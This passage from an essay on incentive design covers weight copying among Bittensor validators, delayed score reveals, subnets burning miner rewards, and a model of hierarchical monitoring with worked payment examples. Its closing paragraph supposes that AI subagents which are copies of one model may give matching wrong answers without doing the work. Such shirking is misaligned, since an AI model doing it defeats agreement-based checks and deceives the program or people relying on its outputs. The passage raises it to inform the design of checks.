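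Bittensor calls this weight copying. Its guide for people who run subnets, *The Weight Copying Problem*, acknowledges that many large copiers used to earn more per token than any single honest validator. They also avoided the cost of testing. If most validators copied, the few who didn't would effectively decide everyone's pay, and a bad miner could keep its old score for a long time. The AI suggestions shown to the Deep Funding jurors carry a similar risk.

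To counter copying, the network has validators submit their scores in encrypted form and reveals them after one or more scoring periods of about 72 minutes each. A copier then has only old scores to use. If the miners' performance has changed, those scores are far from the new consensus and the copier earns less.

Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper by the network's early developers, tested the remedy with historical data from 30 subnets. The simulation added a validator that held 5% of the stake and always copied the latest visible consensus. In 20 subnets, a long enough delay made the copier earn less per token than the median validator. In the other 10, the copier earned more even when the delay was close to a day.

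The copier had reason to continue in all 30 subnets. It could instead have backed an honest validator, which would have kept 18% of the earnings as commission. If the median validator earns 100, a backer with the same stake gets 82, and the copier always earned more than that. The delay could still help in the 20 subnets where it worked, because the copier's backers would earn more by moving their tokens to an honest validator. But some of the historical scores may themselves have been copies, which would make old scores look more accurate than they would be among honest validators.

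Bittensor concedes that hiding scores can't stop copying when the ranking of miners hardly changes. A longer delay in revealing scores also makes good new miners wait longer for recognition, and the network may remove them first. Opentensor therefore advises subnets to protect newcomers from removal for longer if they lengthen the delay.

### Rewards that no miner receives

The rules for scoring miners in the August 2026 guide are much the same as those Lui and Sun studied, but the way subnets compete for funding has changed twice. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how many new tokens each subnet received. The network then gave every subnet its own token and allocated funding according to the tokens' prices. Since November 2025, funding has depended on how much of Bittensor's main token, TAO, people move into or out of each subnet (Gaspar, 2026, *State of Bittensor*).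 That report comes from FalconX, a cryptocurrency broker, and Gaspar also owns a data service that benefits from interest in the network.

The November rule gives a subnet a reason to pay its miners less. When miners sell the tokens they earn, TAO flows out and the subnet's funding falls. The subnet can avoid this by destroying, or "burning", the miners' rewards. Gaspar, citing the tracking site Taostats, reports that 67 of the 128 subnets were burning at least 99% of miners' rewards on 16 April 2026, and only 20 were burning none.

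In those 67 subnets, the scores had almost stopped affecting what anyone earned for doing the work. This could be capture by the people who run the subnets and hold their tokens, since they gain from the extra funding. But a subnet might also burn rewards because no miner has done anything worth paying for, or because it pays its miners some other way. Comparing burn rates before and after November 2025 would help show how much the funding rule contributed. Gaspar expected the network to revise the rule from mid-May 2026 to account for its own token payments. Whether that removes the reason to burn depends on how the new formula treats miners' sales.

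The network's defenders reply that generous rewards are the way to attract the best miners from around the world. They also argue that competition limits how long a bad subnet can last, because the network regularly removes the subnet with the lowest average token price to make room for a new one. Lui and Sun's own data support the defenders on one point, since larger and older subnets had less concentrated stakes.

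In April 2026, Covenant, an AI lab that ran three leading subnets, left the network and accused its co-founder Jacob Steeves of having too much power over it. Covenant sold its subnet tokens, whose prices fell by up to 40% almost at once. Steeves disputed the allegations and suggested that Covenant wanted to raise money for a venture of its own. If Covenant was right, honest validators would offer little protection, because whoever controls the rules can change how their scores affect rewards.

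In most other payment chains, the customer who funds the work loses money when it is bad. Bittensor's miners earn mainly new tokens, so the cost falls on everyone who holds existing ones. Gaspar puts the network's revenue at a little over $17 million a year, while subnets were receiving tokens worth hundreds of millions a year before the 2025 change. A firm that pays for answers can stop buying them, so Bittensor's burn rates and stake shares are a poor guide to how often capture occurs elsewhere. The evidence on copying applies more widely, because members of any panel have the same reason to copy if they see each other's scores and earn more by agreeing, however the panel is funded.

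### Which judge to check first

Bittensor compares validators only with each other. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) examines when paying people for agreement can make them work, and finds that it helps to start from something the principal knows.

In the model, agents research related questions, each with two possible answers. An agent that works learns the answer to its own question, while one that shirks reports an arbitrary answer. The more closely two questions are related, the more likely they are to have the same answer.

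Suppose there are two agents, and working costs each of them 6. The principal knows the answer to one question. The near agent's question has the same answer as the principal's 75% of the time. The far agent's question has the same answer as the near agent's 75% of the time and the same answer as the principal's 62.5% of the time.

The principal can pay the near agent 24 for matching the principal's answer. Working earns the agent 0.75 × 24 − 6 = 12 on average, and guessing earns 0.5 × 24 = 12, so a bonus slightly above 24 makes working the better choice. Since the near agent will then work whatever the far agent does, the principal can pay the far agent the same bonus for matching the near agent. The table compares this chain with three alternatives, leaving out the slight excess in each bonus.

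| How the principal checks the agents | Average total pay | Can both agents shirking be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Near agent against the principal, far agent against the near agent | 36 | No |
| Both agents against the principal | 48 | No |
| Far agent against the principal, near agent against both | 43.5 | No |
| Near agent against both, far agent against the near agent | 31.5 | Yes |

The order of checks matters because checking someone with distant expertise requires a large bonus. If the principal checks the far agent directly, working raises the chance of a match only from 50% to 62.5%, so the bonus must be 48. Ichihashi and colleagues prove that with any number of agents, the cheapest reliable scheme starts with the agent closest to the principal's expertise and works outwards, using each agent to check the next.

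The last arrangement in the table is cheaper because the two agents check each other. The near agent gets 24 only if all three answers match, and the far agent gets 24 for matching the near agent. Each agent is willing to work if it expects the other to. But if the far agent guesses, the near agent makes 3 on average by working and 6 by guessing. If the near agent guesses, the far agent will match it half the time whether it works or guesses, so the far agent guesses too.

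Bittensor's validators depend on each other in the same way, and nobody at the top supplies a known answer. Copying makes their position worse than in the model. Two agents that shirk in the model can't count on matching, but validators who all copy the same published scores agree perfectly.

A subnet could mix test tasks with known answers in among the real ones, which Opentensor suggests but leaves for later work. As with audits of invoices, the penalty for failing must rise as the tests become rarer.

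Ichihashi and colleagues propose a related method that relies on secrecy. The principal usually gives the agents different questions, but occasionally gives some of them the same or closely related ones and offers a large bonus for matching answers. No agent knows when this is happening, so all have a reason to work all the time. As the checks become rarer and the bonuses larger, the average total pay in the example falls towards 24, less than under any arrangement in the table.

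A program that hires subagents could easily assign duplicate tasks in secret. But if the subagents are copies of one model, they may give the same wrong answer without doing the work, so the program would still need some questions whose answers it already knows.
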